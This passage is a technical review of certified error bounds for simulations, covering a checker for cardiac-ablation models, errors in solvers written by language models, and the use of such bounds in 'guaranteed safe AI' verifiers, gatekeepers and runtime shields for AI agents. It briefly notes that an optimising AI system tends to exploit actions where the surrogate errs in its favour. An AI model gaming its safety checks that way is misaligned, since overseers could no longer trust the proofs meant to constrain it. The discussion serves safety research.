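- Damircheli (2026) uses Taylor models, including an allowance for rounding, to make a functional majorant rigorous for obstacle problems. In these problems the solution must stay on one side of a given limit. An American option is an example, because its value can't fall below the payoff from exercising it immediately.

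The number of boxes can become a problem in higher dimensions. Without adaptive refinement, covering a unit interval with boxes of width 0.01 takes 100 boxes, but covering a unit domain in three space dimensions and time takes 100 million.

Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026) extend the idea to neural operators. They bound the network's residual and error over the whole domain by propagating bounds through its layers. This requires the network's weights, whereas computing a majorant requires only the predicted solution and the second field.

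## Electrical impedance in cardiac ablation, checked by a separate program

Classical error bounds assume that the full model's mesh is fine enough. Yano objects in *A Reduced Basis Method with Exact-Solution Certificates for Steady Symmetric Coercive Equations* that engineers often don't verify this rigorously. The assumption is most doubtful where the solution changes abruptly, for example at the edge of an electrode.

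### Bounds against the exact equations

*Reduced Basis Exact Error Estimates with Wavelets* (Ali and Urban, 2015) gives an example in which the classical bound is zero although the answer is wrong. The solution of the test problem is a narrow bump whose position varies. At inputs whose solutions are stored in the basis, the reduced model reproduces the full model, so the bound is zero. On a mesh with 37,249 unknowns, the average error relative to the exact solution at these inputs was 0.0096. Refining the mesh to 2.4 million unknowns cut the error to 0.00009, but the bound was zero on both meshes.

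*A Least-Squares Finite Element Reduced Basis Method* (Chaudhry, Olson and Sentz, 2020) reports a similar discrepancy for a material whose two halves conduct heat differently. The reduced model's error relative to a much finer mesh was four orders of magnitude larger than its error relative to the full model.

Ali and Urban bound the exact error by writing the residual as a sum of wavelets, functions that each describe detail of one size at one place. Up to fixed constants, the dual norm of the residual is a weighted sum of the squared wavelet coefficients. These coefficients shrink at a known rate as the details get finer, so the program can cut off the infinite sum and bound the part it leaves out. At new inputs, the error bound was about 1.8 times the exact error.

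Yano instead bounds the energy of the exact solution from both sides. The exact solution minimises this energy, so any function with the right boundary values gives an upper limit. Any flux that balances the sources exactly gives a lower limit. Yano stores such fluxes alongside the usual basis functions. If every stored flux balances the same sources, so does any weighted sum whose weights add up to 1. The program can therefore compute both limits without returning to the mesh.

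For an elastic beam of varying length, the largest gap between the limits was 2.2 percent of the energy on a mesh with 175 unknowns, and going from three basis functions to five barely changed it. On a mesh with 148,417 unknowns, four basis functions reduced the gap to 0.016 percent. Unlike a classical bound, Yano's stops shrinking when the mesh is too coarse, so the user can detect the problem. The method requires symmetric, coercive equations and sources that are polynomials on each mesh cell.

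### The hypercircle

Yano's limits rest on the same principle as a theorem that Prager and Synge published in 1947. A small circuit illustrates the theorem. A 1-volt battery drives a current through one resistor to a junction, and two more resistors each connect the junction back to the battery. Each resistor is 1 ohm, so the junction is at 1/3 volt and the currents are 0.667, 0.333 and 0.333 amperes.

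Suppose a solver estimates the junction voltage as 0.4 volts. By Ohm's law, the currents would be 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, so more charge would leave the junction than arrive. Suppose it also estimates the currents directly, as 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. These conserve charge, but no junction voltage would produce them.

The squared distance between the two lists of currents is 0.1² + 0² + 0.1² = 0.02. The squared distances from the true currents are 0.0133 for the voltage guess and 0.0067 for the current guess, which also add up to 0.02. The three lists therefore form a right-angled triangle with the true currents at the right angle. Neither guess can be further from the true currents than the two guesses are from each other, and anyone can compute that distance without knowing the true currents. The true currents also lie on a sphere, called the hypercircle, that has the two guesses at opposite ends of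 a diameter.

The right angle follows from the two conditions on the guesses. The voltage guess is exact at the battery, so its only error is at the junction. The errors of the current guess cancel at the junction because the true and guessed currents both conserve charge there. Multiplying the two sets of errors together and adding the products therefore gives zero.

In a conducting body, the potential u satisfies ∇·(σ∇u) = 0, where σ is the conductivity. Let v be any potential with the correct values on the electrodes, and F any current that conserves charge exactly and doesn't cross insulating walls. Then

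‖σ∇v − σ∇u‖² + ‖σ∇u − F‖² = ‖σ∇v − F‖².

Here ‖·‖² is the integral of the squared current density divided by σ. The distance on the right, called η, bounds the error of both v and F. *A posteriori error estimation for coarse or distorted meshes* (2026) points out that the constant in this bound is 1. The user therefore doesn't need a stability constant. As with a functional majorant, a poor F only makes the bound looser. The current of an ordinary finite element solution usually isn't balanced. *The Prager-Synge theorem in reconstruction based a posteriori error estimation* (2019) describes how to build a balanced current from that solution.

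The same guessed voltages and currents also bound the impedance. The guessed voltages would dissipate 0.68 watts, which is more than the true circuit dissipates, so the true impedance is at least 1/0.68 = 1.47 ohms. The guessed currents would dissipate 0.74 watts while carrying 0.7 amperes, so the impedance is at most 0.74/0.7² = 1.51 ohms. The true value is 1.5 ohms. The width of this interval shrinks with the square of η, so fields with a relative error of 10⁻⁴ determine the impedance to about 10⁻⁸.

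### Mapping the tissue that dies

Pulsed field ablation destroys small areas of heart muscle with strong electric pulses, which permanently damage the cell membranes. Engineers predict the size of the lesion by computing where the electric field exceeds a lethal threshold. In *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models*, Dovelos (2026) applied the hypercircle to a model of a cylindrical electrode, 1.25 mm in radius, touching heart muscle and surrounded by blood. He proved that the model's impedance lies between 93.9502742 and 93.9502758 ohms.

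He also divided the tissue into rings 0.25 mm wide and computed lower and upper bounds on the root-mean-square field in each. A ring is proven lethal if both bounds are above the threshold, proven spared if both are below it, and otherwise undecided. At 1,000 volts and a threshold of 700 V/cm, the lesion is between 3.50 and 3.75 mm deep. This depth is based on the root-mean-square field over each whole ring, so a spared ring may still contain points above the threshold.

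One set of certificates can cover a range of conductivities. The conditions on v and F don't involve the conductivity σ, so a weighted average of two valid certificates is valid for any conductivity. With 17 certificates, Dovelos covered every case in which blood conducts 1.7 to 3.75 times as well as muscle, and the depth stayed between 3.50 and 3.75 mm.

The threshold itself matters more. If it can lie anywhere between 600 and 800 V/cm, the range of depths widens to 3.25–4.25 mm. Published estimates of the threshold differ by more than this 200 V/cm. One study that Dovelos cites found that thresholds of about 270–500 V/cm fit measured lesion depths and thresholds of 790–1,000 V/cm fit measured widths.

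Even so, a bound on the numerical error helps explain disagreements between models. For a catheter with two electrodes at 500 volts, a model by Meckes and colleagues predicts a depth of 2.28 mm, while Dovelos certifies 2.75–3.00 mm. Numerical error in his own calculation can't explain the difference, so it must come from the models' assumptions, including parts of the geometry that he had to guess, or from numerical error in the other model.

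### The independent checker

Dovelos uses one program to compute the fields and another to check them. The solver returns a certificate made up of the potential and a stream function, both stored as values on a grid. The change in the stream function between two points determines how much current passes between them. These changes add up to zero around any closed loop, so the current conserves charge exactly, even if the solver got the stored values wrong.

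The checker never runs the solver. It reads a written specification of the geometry, conductivities and boundary conditions, and then takes four steps:

1. It checks that the grid fits the geometry.
2. It checks that the potential has exactly the specified values on the electrode and the ground, and that the stream function is constant along each insulating wall, so that no current crosses the wall.
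3. It reconstructs the polynomial on each grid cell from the stored values.
4. It integrates the polynomials exactly and computes the bounds.

The fourth step uses ball arithmetic, a form of interval arithmetic that represents a number by a midpoint and a radius. For example, the product of 2 ± 0.1 and 3 ± 0.1 is 6 ± 0.51, which includes every possible product. The program enlarges the radius after each operation to cover the rounding error. The values in a single certificate are exact binary numbers rather than ranges, so the radii only have to cover rounding error. At 256 bits of precision, or about 77 decimal digits, the radii stay tiny.

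Other methods often leave these errors out. Ruel, Chamoin and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of PGD reduced-order models with separated spatial variables*, also use the Prager–Synge theorem to bound a reduced model's error against the exact equations, but they assume that integration and solver errors are negligible. Rounding can matter even in small problems. In a one-dimensional test in *Accurate and efficient evaluation of the a posteriori error estimator*, the usual error-bound formula became invalid for tolerances below 10⁻⁷ with only seven basis functions.

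A user of Dovelos's checker has to trust about 220 lines of specification, 790 lines of checking code and two software libraries. A faster version adds about 600 lines and uses ordinary double precision, so it also depends on assumptions about how the computer rounds. Dovelos has tested both versions but hasn't formally verified them. Neither version can detect a mistake in the specification, so if the specified conductivity is wrong, the checker certifies the answer to the wrong problem.

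Many solvers return only a potential. For these, a program called the adapter computes a matching stream function, which takes about as long as solving the original problem. The user doesn't have to trust the adapter, because the checker examines its output too. With the adapter, even a potential of zero everywhere inside the domain gets an almost exact upper limit on the impedance, so the user has to judge the solver by the lower limit and η.

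### Wrong programs that converge

Engineers usually check a simulation with a mesh convergence study, in which they solve the problem on successively finer meshes to see whether the answers converge. If one refinement changes the answer by 1 and the next changes it by 0.4, the convergence ratio is 0.4, and they can extrapolate the limit and put an error band around it. This tests whether the program converges, but not whether it solves the right equations.

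In his follow-up, *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos put five one-line bugs into a correct program, one at a time. The correct impedance is 93.95 ohms. All five buggy versions converged, with ratios between 0.29 and 0.45, so a mesh study would not have revealed the bugs, but the checker caught all of them.

| Bug | Reported impedance (ohms) | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 | rejected |
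| Voltage applied only to the electrode's bottom face | 390.9 | rejected |
| Conductivities of blood and muscle swapped | 136.7 | refuted: must be 88.62–93.98 |
| Factor for rotational symmetry missing | 0.393 | refuted: must be 40.34–93.98 |
| Factor 2π missing from the current | 590.0 | refuted: must be 93.90–93.98 |

"Rejected" means the potential had wrong boundary values, so the checker computed no bounds. "Refuted" means the reported impedance was outside the proven interval. The insulated boundary would be the hardest bug to notice, because its result is only 0.2 percent off. Testing the code on a problem with a known solution could also expose such bugs, but that is separate work and does not verify the result of a particular run.

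Dovelos also asked language models to write three solvers from the specification:

- Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a correct program of 88 lines. The checker certified its impedance, 93.8997 ohms, to within 0.1 percent.
- Qwen 3.8, a smaller open model, wrote a program that set the boundary values but left them out of the equations for the interior. The potential was therefore zero at every interior point. The reported impedance was too small by a factor of 1.5 million, yet it converged smoothly. The checker found it unsupported, because the proven interval ran from 0.00006 to 93.98 ohms.
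- Another program by Qwen crashed and produced no valid potential, although it reported to the operating system that it had finished normally.

Three programs are too few to estimate how often language models make such mistakes, and the two models worked under different conditions. Dovelos cites a larger benchmark in which 39 to 40 percent of the generated input files ran without error but described the wrong equations.

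For correct programs, a good mesh study can be more informative than the certificate, because the certificate's bound for each ring of tissue uses η for the whole domain and is much looser than the study's band. But that band is only an estimate. With FEniCSx, a widely used finite element package, a study on meshes without refinement at the electrode's corners converged steadily and gave a band of 93.5687 to 93.9499 ohms, which just misses the true value. A more cautious safety factor would have included it. The certified intervals contained the true value on every mesh.

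### Networks that predict basis weights

Dovelos trained two small neural networks to predict the weights of stored basis functions for both the potential and the stream function. The first network takes the conductivity ratio as its input, and its basis came from 17 full solutions. The second also takes the electrode length, and its basis came from 64 full solutions. The program sets the boundary values exactly, so every prediction is a valid certificate and needs no adapter.

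He compared the certified intervals with split conformal prediction, which sets its margins from held-out examples, as conformal risk control does. With 20 examples and a coverage target of 90 percent, the margin is the 19th smallest of the 20 errors.

| Test inputs | Largest true error | Width of certified interval | Certified intervals that hold | Conformal intervals that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
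| One input, inside training range | 0.00012% | at most 0.0021% | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| One input, outside | 1.3% | 0.8–15% | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Two inputs, inside | 0.00024% | at most 0.0019% | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Two inputs, outside | 2.8% | 0.27–25% | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Inside the training range, the two kinds of interval were similarly narrow. Outside it, all 14 conformal intervals failed, because the errors were at least nine times the margin. The conformal guarantee didn't apply there, since it holds on average for inputs from the same distribution as the held-out examples. The certified intervals widened as the predictions got worse, so a user could tell which answers were still good enough. Conformal prediction has the advantage of requiring neither the equations nor the whole solution.

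The first network also predicted the impedance directly, as a single number. This prediction was off by 0.02 to 0.9 percent for inputs inside the training range and by 19 to 140 percent for inputs outside it, and the checker refuted it at every test input. Computing the impedance from the predicted potential was far more accurate.

These networks succeeded where the option-pricing networks failed, but their task was easier. They had one or two inputs instead of six, no time steps, and at most 24 weights to predict.

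### Fourier neural operators and thin cells

Dovelos also tested Fourier neural operators, which predict the value at every grid point separately. The first version used a uniform grid with 0.2 mm spacing. Its intervals were valid, but their lower limits were at most 0.14 ohms, while the true impedances were 30 to 264 ohms. The main cause was the grid, which is too coarse for the field at the edge of the electrode. When Dovelos sampled an accurate solution on the same grid, the lower limits were just as poor.

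He then trained an operator directly on the checker's grid to predict both fields. In one test, its median error in the potential was only 0.36 millivolts for an applied voltage of 1 volt. But every certified interval was at least a thousand times as wide as the impedance, and the impedance computed from the predicted potential was 98 to 99 percent too low.

The cause is the shape of the grid. Where the electrode meets its insulating shaft, the potential varies so sharply that the grid needs cells one nanometre wide. The grid lines run across the whole domain, so they also create long thin cells far from the electrode. More than 9,000 cells are thinner than 10 nanometres.

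If the error in the potential changes by δ across a cell of width h, it creates a false field of δ/h. The energy of this field is proportional to its square times the width of the cell, or δ²/h. The same error therefore adds a million times as much energy in a cell one nanometre wide as in a cell one millimetre wide. A difference of 0.1 millivolts across a nanometre is a field of 100,000 volts per metre, although the true potential changes by less than a microvolt across most of these thin cells. The stored basis functions vary smoothly across the thin cells, and so does any weighted sum of them, but the predictions of a network that computes each value separately need not.

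Dovelos tried two remedies. One was further training on the energy of the error instead of the error at the grid points. This reduced η by a factor of four to six and made the intervals about ten times narrower, but their width was still more than 100 times the impedance.

The other remedy was to replace each prediction with the closest weighted sum of 12 basis functions. For the operator trained on grid-point errors, this reduced the interval width inside the training range to between 0.16 and 4 times the impedance, which is still too wide to be useful. In the true solution, the weights fall below 0.001 after the fourth basis function, but the operator's errors contributed about 0.01 to every weight. The later functions vary more sharply, so even small errors in their weights add a lot of energy. Using 24 or 48 functions made the intervals wider, as did applying this step to the operator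 trained on energy.

Dovelos didn't tune these operators and trained them on only 32 and 64 solutions. An operator designed for such a grid, or one that works on a grid without thin cells, might do much better.

### The time a check takes

The networks that predict basis weights take about a millisecond, but the faster checker takes about a second. On the same grid, Dovelos's own solver takes 9.5 seconds and FEniCSx takes 3.8, so a certified prediction is only about nine times as fast as his solver and 3.5 times as fast as FEniCSx. Computing the 64 training solutions for the second network would take his solver about ten minutes, which the network would save over roughly 70 queries.

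The check is slow because it examines every cell of the grid. Yano's method avoids this by computing the necessary integrals in advance, but then the user has to trust the precomputed data. Dovelos also notes that a reduced model with the same 12 basis functions could produce a certificate without any network. His experiments therefore show that a checker can certify a network's predictions, but they don't show that a network is necessary for this problem.

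### How far the results extend

This form of the hypercircle requires a linear, steady, elliptic problem. Dovelos expects the method to extend to three dimensions and to tissue whose conductivity rises with the field, but he tested it only on models with rotational symmetry and fixed conductivities. Flows that change over time, such as those in natural convection, would need a different certificate.

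The evidence also comes from a single author, Dovelos, who wrote the specification, the checker, the adapter and most of the solvers. FEniCSx provides some independent confirmation, because it computed both fields itself and received the same bounds as his solver, but it used his formulation for the stream function. His checker, solver and adapter share the code that assigns grid points to boundaries, so an error there would affect all three. He has published the code and the stored programs, so others can repeat the tests.

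## World models for AI safety proofs

Dovelos's checker lets engineers use answers from a program they don't trust. Some AI safety researchers want a similar arrangement for the decisions of AI systems. The AI system would propose an action, and a trusted program would allow it only with a proof that the consequences are acceptable. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI. Each version has three components:

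- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its environment.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system controls the load and cooling of a power transformer whose windings must stay below 100 degrees. The world model could be the heat equation for the transformer, with permitted ranges for weather and customer demand. The specification is the 100-degree limit, and the verifier has to prove that the windings stay below it for all permitted weather and demand. Without a world model, the verifier could only prove statements about the controller's inputs and outputs, for example that it never switches off both pumps.

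Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence, because testers may miss failures that users later find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent for a more theoretical approach. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

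### Models that err on the safe side

The world model has to cover all future effects that matter for the specification and, "if feasible", conservatively over-approximate them. A conservative model includes everything that can happen, and may also include things that can't. If the windings can reach anything from 80 to 85 degrees in the next hour, a model that predicts 78 to 88 is conservative, but one that predicts 81 to 84 is not.

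With an error bound, a verifier can make a surrogate a conservative model of the full one by widening every prediction by the bound. The result is an example of what Dalrymple and colleagues call a "sound abstraction", a simpler model that allows a corresponding move whenever the detailed system can move from one state to another.

They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

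| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models written by people |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

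On this scale, a certified reduced model of the transformer would probably reach level 3. Its error bound proves it stays close to the heat equation, but experts would still have to vouch for the equation and the material data. Level 4 would need a proof that connects the heat equation to fundamental physics. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building such models in layers, as physicists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. The error bound could supply only the last layer, between the equation and the reduced model.

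They also rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and consider only the top three levels strong enough. Level 9 requires a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of failure. The argument for that limit can use a guaranteed error bound, but not an error estimate. The safety proof for the space station relied partly on a simulated error bound and reached the wrong conclusion.

### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on such proofs through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, called the original plan a "gatekeeper". AI systems would help experts write world models in a language that people can audit, and would also search for proofs, returning each with a certificate that lets a simple program confirm the result. Computer scientists call an algorithm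 that returns such evidence a certifying algorithm, and Dovelos relates his own checker to this idea.

Dalrymple wanted to begin with applications that are "known in principle" and "predictable in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agree on how the system works and can measure it in enough detail, and that small differences in the starting state don't make the forecast useless. The last condition excludes long forecasts of chaotic flows. The remaining difficulty should be that the system has many moving parts or, less preferably, that "it's just really inefficient to compute", which is the difficulty reduced models address.

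An appendix of open questions is even more relevant to certified surrogates. In it, Dalrymple asks whether a proof could use "abstractions and approximations that have certified error bounds", and whether this would work for discretised solutions of partial differential equations. The question appeared in an early draft.

By November 2025, ARIA had stopped selecting a team for the programme's machine learning part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose AI systems would soon have many of the abilities this team was supposed to develop. In May 2026, Ammann set out the revised programme in a second version of *Safeguarded AI*. The programme moves £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers a timely international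 agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

Its first focus is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections in critical infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had already shown that this kind of protection can work in its HACMS programme, where verified software components withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, including a helicopter. Ammann plans to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

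This order makes certified surrogates less relevant to the programme for now. The firewall's code already defines its behaviour exactly, so a proof about the firewall doesn't need a fast approximation of a differential equation. The programme ends in late 2027, which leaves little time for the physical applications where surrogates could help.

### An error budget for the transformer

Suppose the verifier uses a reduced model of the transformer, and the highest temperature this model predicts under any permitted conditions is 92 degrees.

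| Item | Degrees |
|---|---|
| Highest temperature in the surrogate | 92 |
| Bound on the surrogate error | 1.5 |
| Bound on the discretisation error | 0.5 |
| Highest possible temperature according to the equations | 94 |
| Limit | 100 |
| Left for the gap between the equations and the transformer | 6 |

Together, the two bounds prove that the exact solution of the equations never exceeds 94 degrees. A classical certificate supplies only the 1.5-degree bound, so the engineer needs a separate proof of the 0.5-degree bound. If the 0.5 came from comparing two meshes, it would be only an estimate, and so would the 94.

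The remaining 6 degrees have to cover everything that the equations leave out or get wrong, and the calculation doesn't show whether 6 is enough. Suppose the air is at 32 degrees, so that the calculation puts the windings at most 62 degrees above it. Under a simple cooling law, this difference is inversely proportional to the heat transfer coefficient. If dust on the radiators makes the true coefficient 10 percent lower than the specified one, the difference can reach 69 degrees, and the windings can reach almost 101. A perfect surrogate would have widened the margin by only 1.5 degrees.

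The engineer can account for part of this risk in the proof by letting the coefficient vary by 10 percent in the world model. The surrogate's maximum then rises from 92 to 98.7 degrees. If the error bounds stay the same, the total is 100.7 degrees, so the proof fails. Reducing the heat output by 5 percent lowers the total to 97.3 degrees, and the proof succeeds. The guarantee now covers dusty radiators, but the transformer carries less load.

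The error bound of 1.5 also has to hold for every run that the maximum of 92 covers. Certifying runs one at a time can't establish this, because the permitted weather and demand can combine in infinitely many ways. The engineer could instead compute the bound on a grid of inputs and prove a limit on how much it changes between grid points. If the bound is at most 1.2 at every grid point and can rise by at most 0.3 between points, it is at most 1.5 everywhere. With many inputs, the grid becomes very large, as it did for the electromagnetic cavity.

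A fast surrogate would help most with the search for a proof. If the search needs a million runs of the world model, it takes 116 days at ten seconds per run, but less than three hours at ten milliseconds per run, plus the time to prepare the surrogate. Average accuracy isn't enough, because an AI system, like any optimiser, will tend to find the actions where the surrogate errs in its favour.

### Dickson's critique

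In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that strong guarantees about physical outcomes are not possible in the near future because of the gap between models and the world. He thinks researchers can at best prove statements about rough approximations of the world, over short periods. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out internal faults in its landing software, but they did not prove anything about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80 percent of the risk.

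Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. A reduced model wouldn't remove this obstacle, because building one requires running the full model several times. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some of the proposed proofs about DNA would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

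One commenter replied that Dickson was attacking an exaggerated version of the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human body. But Dickson's objection applies in full to another proposal in the same paper, an AI system that uses a world model of how molecules cause disease to verify whether the risk from any given sequence is below a set limit.

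Steve Omohundro, who had proposed similar proofs with Max Tegmark, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He argued that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, so they don't have to verify every possible system. He also expected AI to make proofs quick and easy to produce. ARIA's reasons for changing course support this expectation, but easier proofs don't reduce the difference between the equations and the transformer.

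Omohundro relied on physics to fill that gap. He argued that the fundamental laws governing everyday life are known, and that experiments and theory connect the models used in each branch of engineering to those laws. Other commenters disagreed about how firm these connections are. One held that physicists know what they leave out at each step from particle physics to fluids and solids. Another replied that the approximations differ between applications and usually rely on measurements at the higher level, and that this gap would defeat formal verification. A reduced model's error bound can't settle the dispute, because it takes the heat equation as given.

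Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three replies:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, as with the dusty radiators. This works for uncertainties that the engineer has thought of.
- An AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would itself need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This reply is weaker, because a plan only has to succeed in the situation that actually occurs, and the AI system can correct it along the way. A safety proof has to cover every permitted situation in advance.
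- Every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it lets outsiders challenge the assumptions, but it doesn't make them correct.

They also calculate that if the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε in each step, a proof over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step lasts an hour and ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is 99.8 percent over a day but only 42 percent over a year. Engineers would have to estimate ε from experience with the system, because it can't be computed from a residual.

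### Checking each action before it happens

The formula favours proofs that cover short periods and are renewed often. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. This would also suit surrogates, because many of their error bounds grow with time.

*Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives an error bound that a controller can compute for each plan. The controller runs the full model for only one step and compares the result with the reduced model's prediction to get the first error. It then bounds the later errors step by step, as in the time-dependent flows.

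These bounds hold only within a region of states, so the program also checks that every predicted state lies inside that region, with room for the error. Suppose the region ends at 95 degrees. A prediction of 94.2 with a bound of 0.6 passes, because the true value is at most 94.8. A prediction of 94.6 with the same bound fails, because the true value could be as high as 95.2. The plan may still be safe, but the program can no longer prove it. An AI system's operator would be warned which action could take the state outside the region before the system carries it out.

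After a warning, another controller has to take over. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup system because switching off can be dangerous, for example in a moving car. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a filter that works this way with learned components. It simulates the proposed action followed by a learned safety policy, and treats the possible error as a disturbance of limited size. This gives a tube around the predicted path, and the filter approves the action only if the whole tube avoids unsafe states. A surrogate's error bound could supply part of the disturbance limit.

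Another kind of learned component is a neural certificate, a network that assigns each state a number and is meant to be used to prove that unsafe states are out of reach. Like the simulation function in the space station proofs, it must satisfy certain inequalities, which a trained network may violate in some states. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) checks these inequalities only in the region that the system may enter soon, instead of everywhere in advance. The paper tests the method on a satellite approaching another object. Ammann includes neural certificates in ARIA's programme because checking one takes much less work than finding it.

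An AI system could use a neural surrogate with a checker in a similar way. It would plan with the network and attach the predicted temperature field to each proposed action. Dovelos's checker needs only a specification and a certificate, not the network's weights, so a company could retrain or replace the network without verifying it again. The checker takes about a second, which would be fast enough for an electrical transformer but not for a drone. It also handles only steady problems, so a transformer with a changing load would need a different certificate.

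Error bounds could make it easier to notice a faulty world model. Suppose the surrogate predicts 90 degrees for the current conditions, with a total numerical error of at most 2, and a sensor accurate to half a degree reads 93. The true temperature is then at least 92.5, but the exact solution of the equations is at most 92. At least half a degree of the difference must come from errors in the equations or their inputs, such as a wrong cooling coefficient. Without the error bound, the surrogate's numerical error could explain the whole difference.

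### People, markets and software

Computing a residual requires equations, and nobody has reliable equations for human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues instead propose a nondeterministic world model, which specifies a set of possible behaviours rather than predicting one. The verifier then checks them all. Certified surrogates can already handle simple cases of this kind. For example, electricity customers affect the transformer only through their demand. The proof can let demand vary freely between two limits, like the disturbances to the space station, and still use the heat equation to compute the residual.

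Choosing the limits is the hard part. If they are too wide, the proof fails or capacity goes to waste, and if they are too narrow, a heatwave can push demand outside them. Markets are harder because traders react to one another and to the AI system's actions. Limits wide enough to include every possible reaction might exclude no dangerous outcomes. Ammann suggests that verification of macroeconomic, climate and epidemic models may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

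Software has exact rules, but they are of little use for a residual bound. Changing one character of a password can make a system refuse access, so no stability constant limits the effect of a small error. Engineers can prove many properties of a program directly from its code, but proving that it won't harm other software is much harder. A commenter on Dickson's essay gave the example of a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To rule this out, the world model would need to contain that server's code, including the bug.

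Records of past behaviour can replace equations if a statistical guarantee is enough. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) puts an AI agent behind a shield, a filter that blocks some actions in each state. The method uses logs of what happened after earlier actions to compute an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. This limit holds, at a chosen confidence level, for every agent behind the same shield, so an operator can install a new model without repeating the calculation.

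Collecting a hundred times as many logs makes the statistical margin about ten times smaller, provided the logs cover the relevant states and actions. The theorem also assumes that the user has listed every state that can follow each action. If an agent's action leads to a state that isn't on the list, the guarantee no longer applies.

### World models learned from video

Many AI developers use the term "world model" for a neural network that learns from video or other sensor data to predict what will happen next. No known equation governs the pixels, so the developer cannot check a prediction by substituting it into one. The developer can compare the prediction with what the camera later records, but by then the action has happened. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that learned world models can predict well, but that the operating assumptions,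 uncertainty bounds and safety constraints needed for a safety argument often remain outside the model.

For some objects in a video, engineers could still form a residual. Suppose a network predicts that a falling ball will be at heights of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.85 metres at intervals of a tenth of a second. These heights imply a downward acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. In free fall it should be 9.8, so the residual is 4.8, and the prediction is wrong if the object really is a ball and only gravity acts on it. If the object is a balloon, the free-fall equation does not apply and the network's prediction may be right.

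*Reduced-Order Models* (2026) discusses a different guarantee for learned world models, about the structure of their internal variables. This guarantee holds only if the variables follow a Gaussian distribution, with noise whose statistics don't change over time, and it doesn't bound the error of any particular prediction.

### Switches

Many physical systems also contain switches, and a small numerical error can change whether a surrogate predicts that a switch will operate. Suppose a relay disconnects the transformer at 95 degrees. If the surrogate predicts 94.8 degrees with an error bound of 0.5, the relay may or may not trip, and the temperature an hour later will be very different depending on whether it does. The verifier has to follow both cases, and ten such uncertain events could produce 1,024 of them.

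The controller can avoid this by keeping the predicted temperature below 94.5, because the error bound then proves that the relay won't trip. But when switching is part of normal operation, the verifier has to handle the combinations. Ammann wants ARIA's modelling language to combine discrete control with continuous dynamics. That would let engineers describe such a system in one world model, but it wouldn't reduce the number of combinations.

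### The state of published work

No published safety proof in the guaranteed safe AI tradition appears to use a reduced model's error bound. The closest work seems to be *Reduced-Order Models*, which argues that learned world models need error bounds like those of reduced models. It compares the parts of an AI world model with an existing system for controlling temperatures in a facility, which plans its settings with a reduced model and applies them to real hardware. In the comparison, an analytical error bound, a range of conditions where the model interpolates, and a limit on how far it may extrapolate together take the place of the verifier. The bound is available before the system makes a prediction, unlike a residual certificate, which applies to one particular answer.

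In control engineering, *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) gives general conditions under which engineers can design a controller on a smaller or learned model and still guarantee the safety of the original system. The conditions don't require a particular kind of model or controller, so a reduced-order model with certified error bounds could in principle meet them.

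The idea that a residual bound could serve as the error term in a safety proof about an AI system is inferred from two separate literatures, and no one has measured how tight such a proof would be. An electrical transformer or a cooling system would be a reasonable first test, because its equations are known and its temperature is easy to measure.
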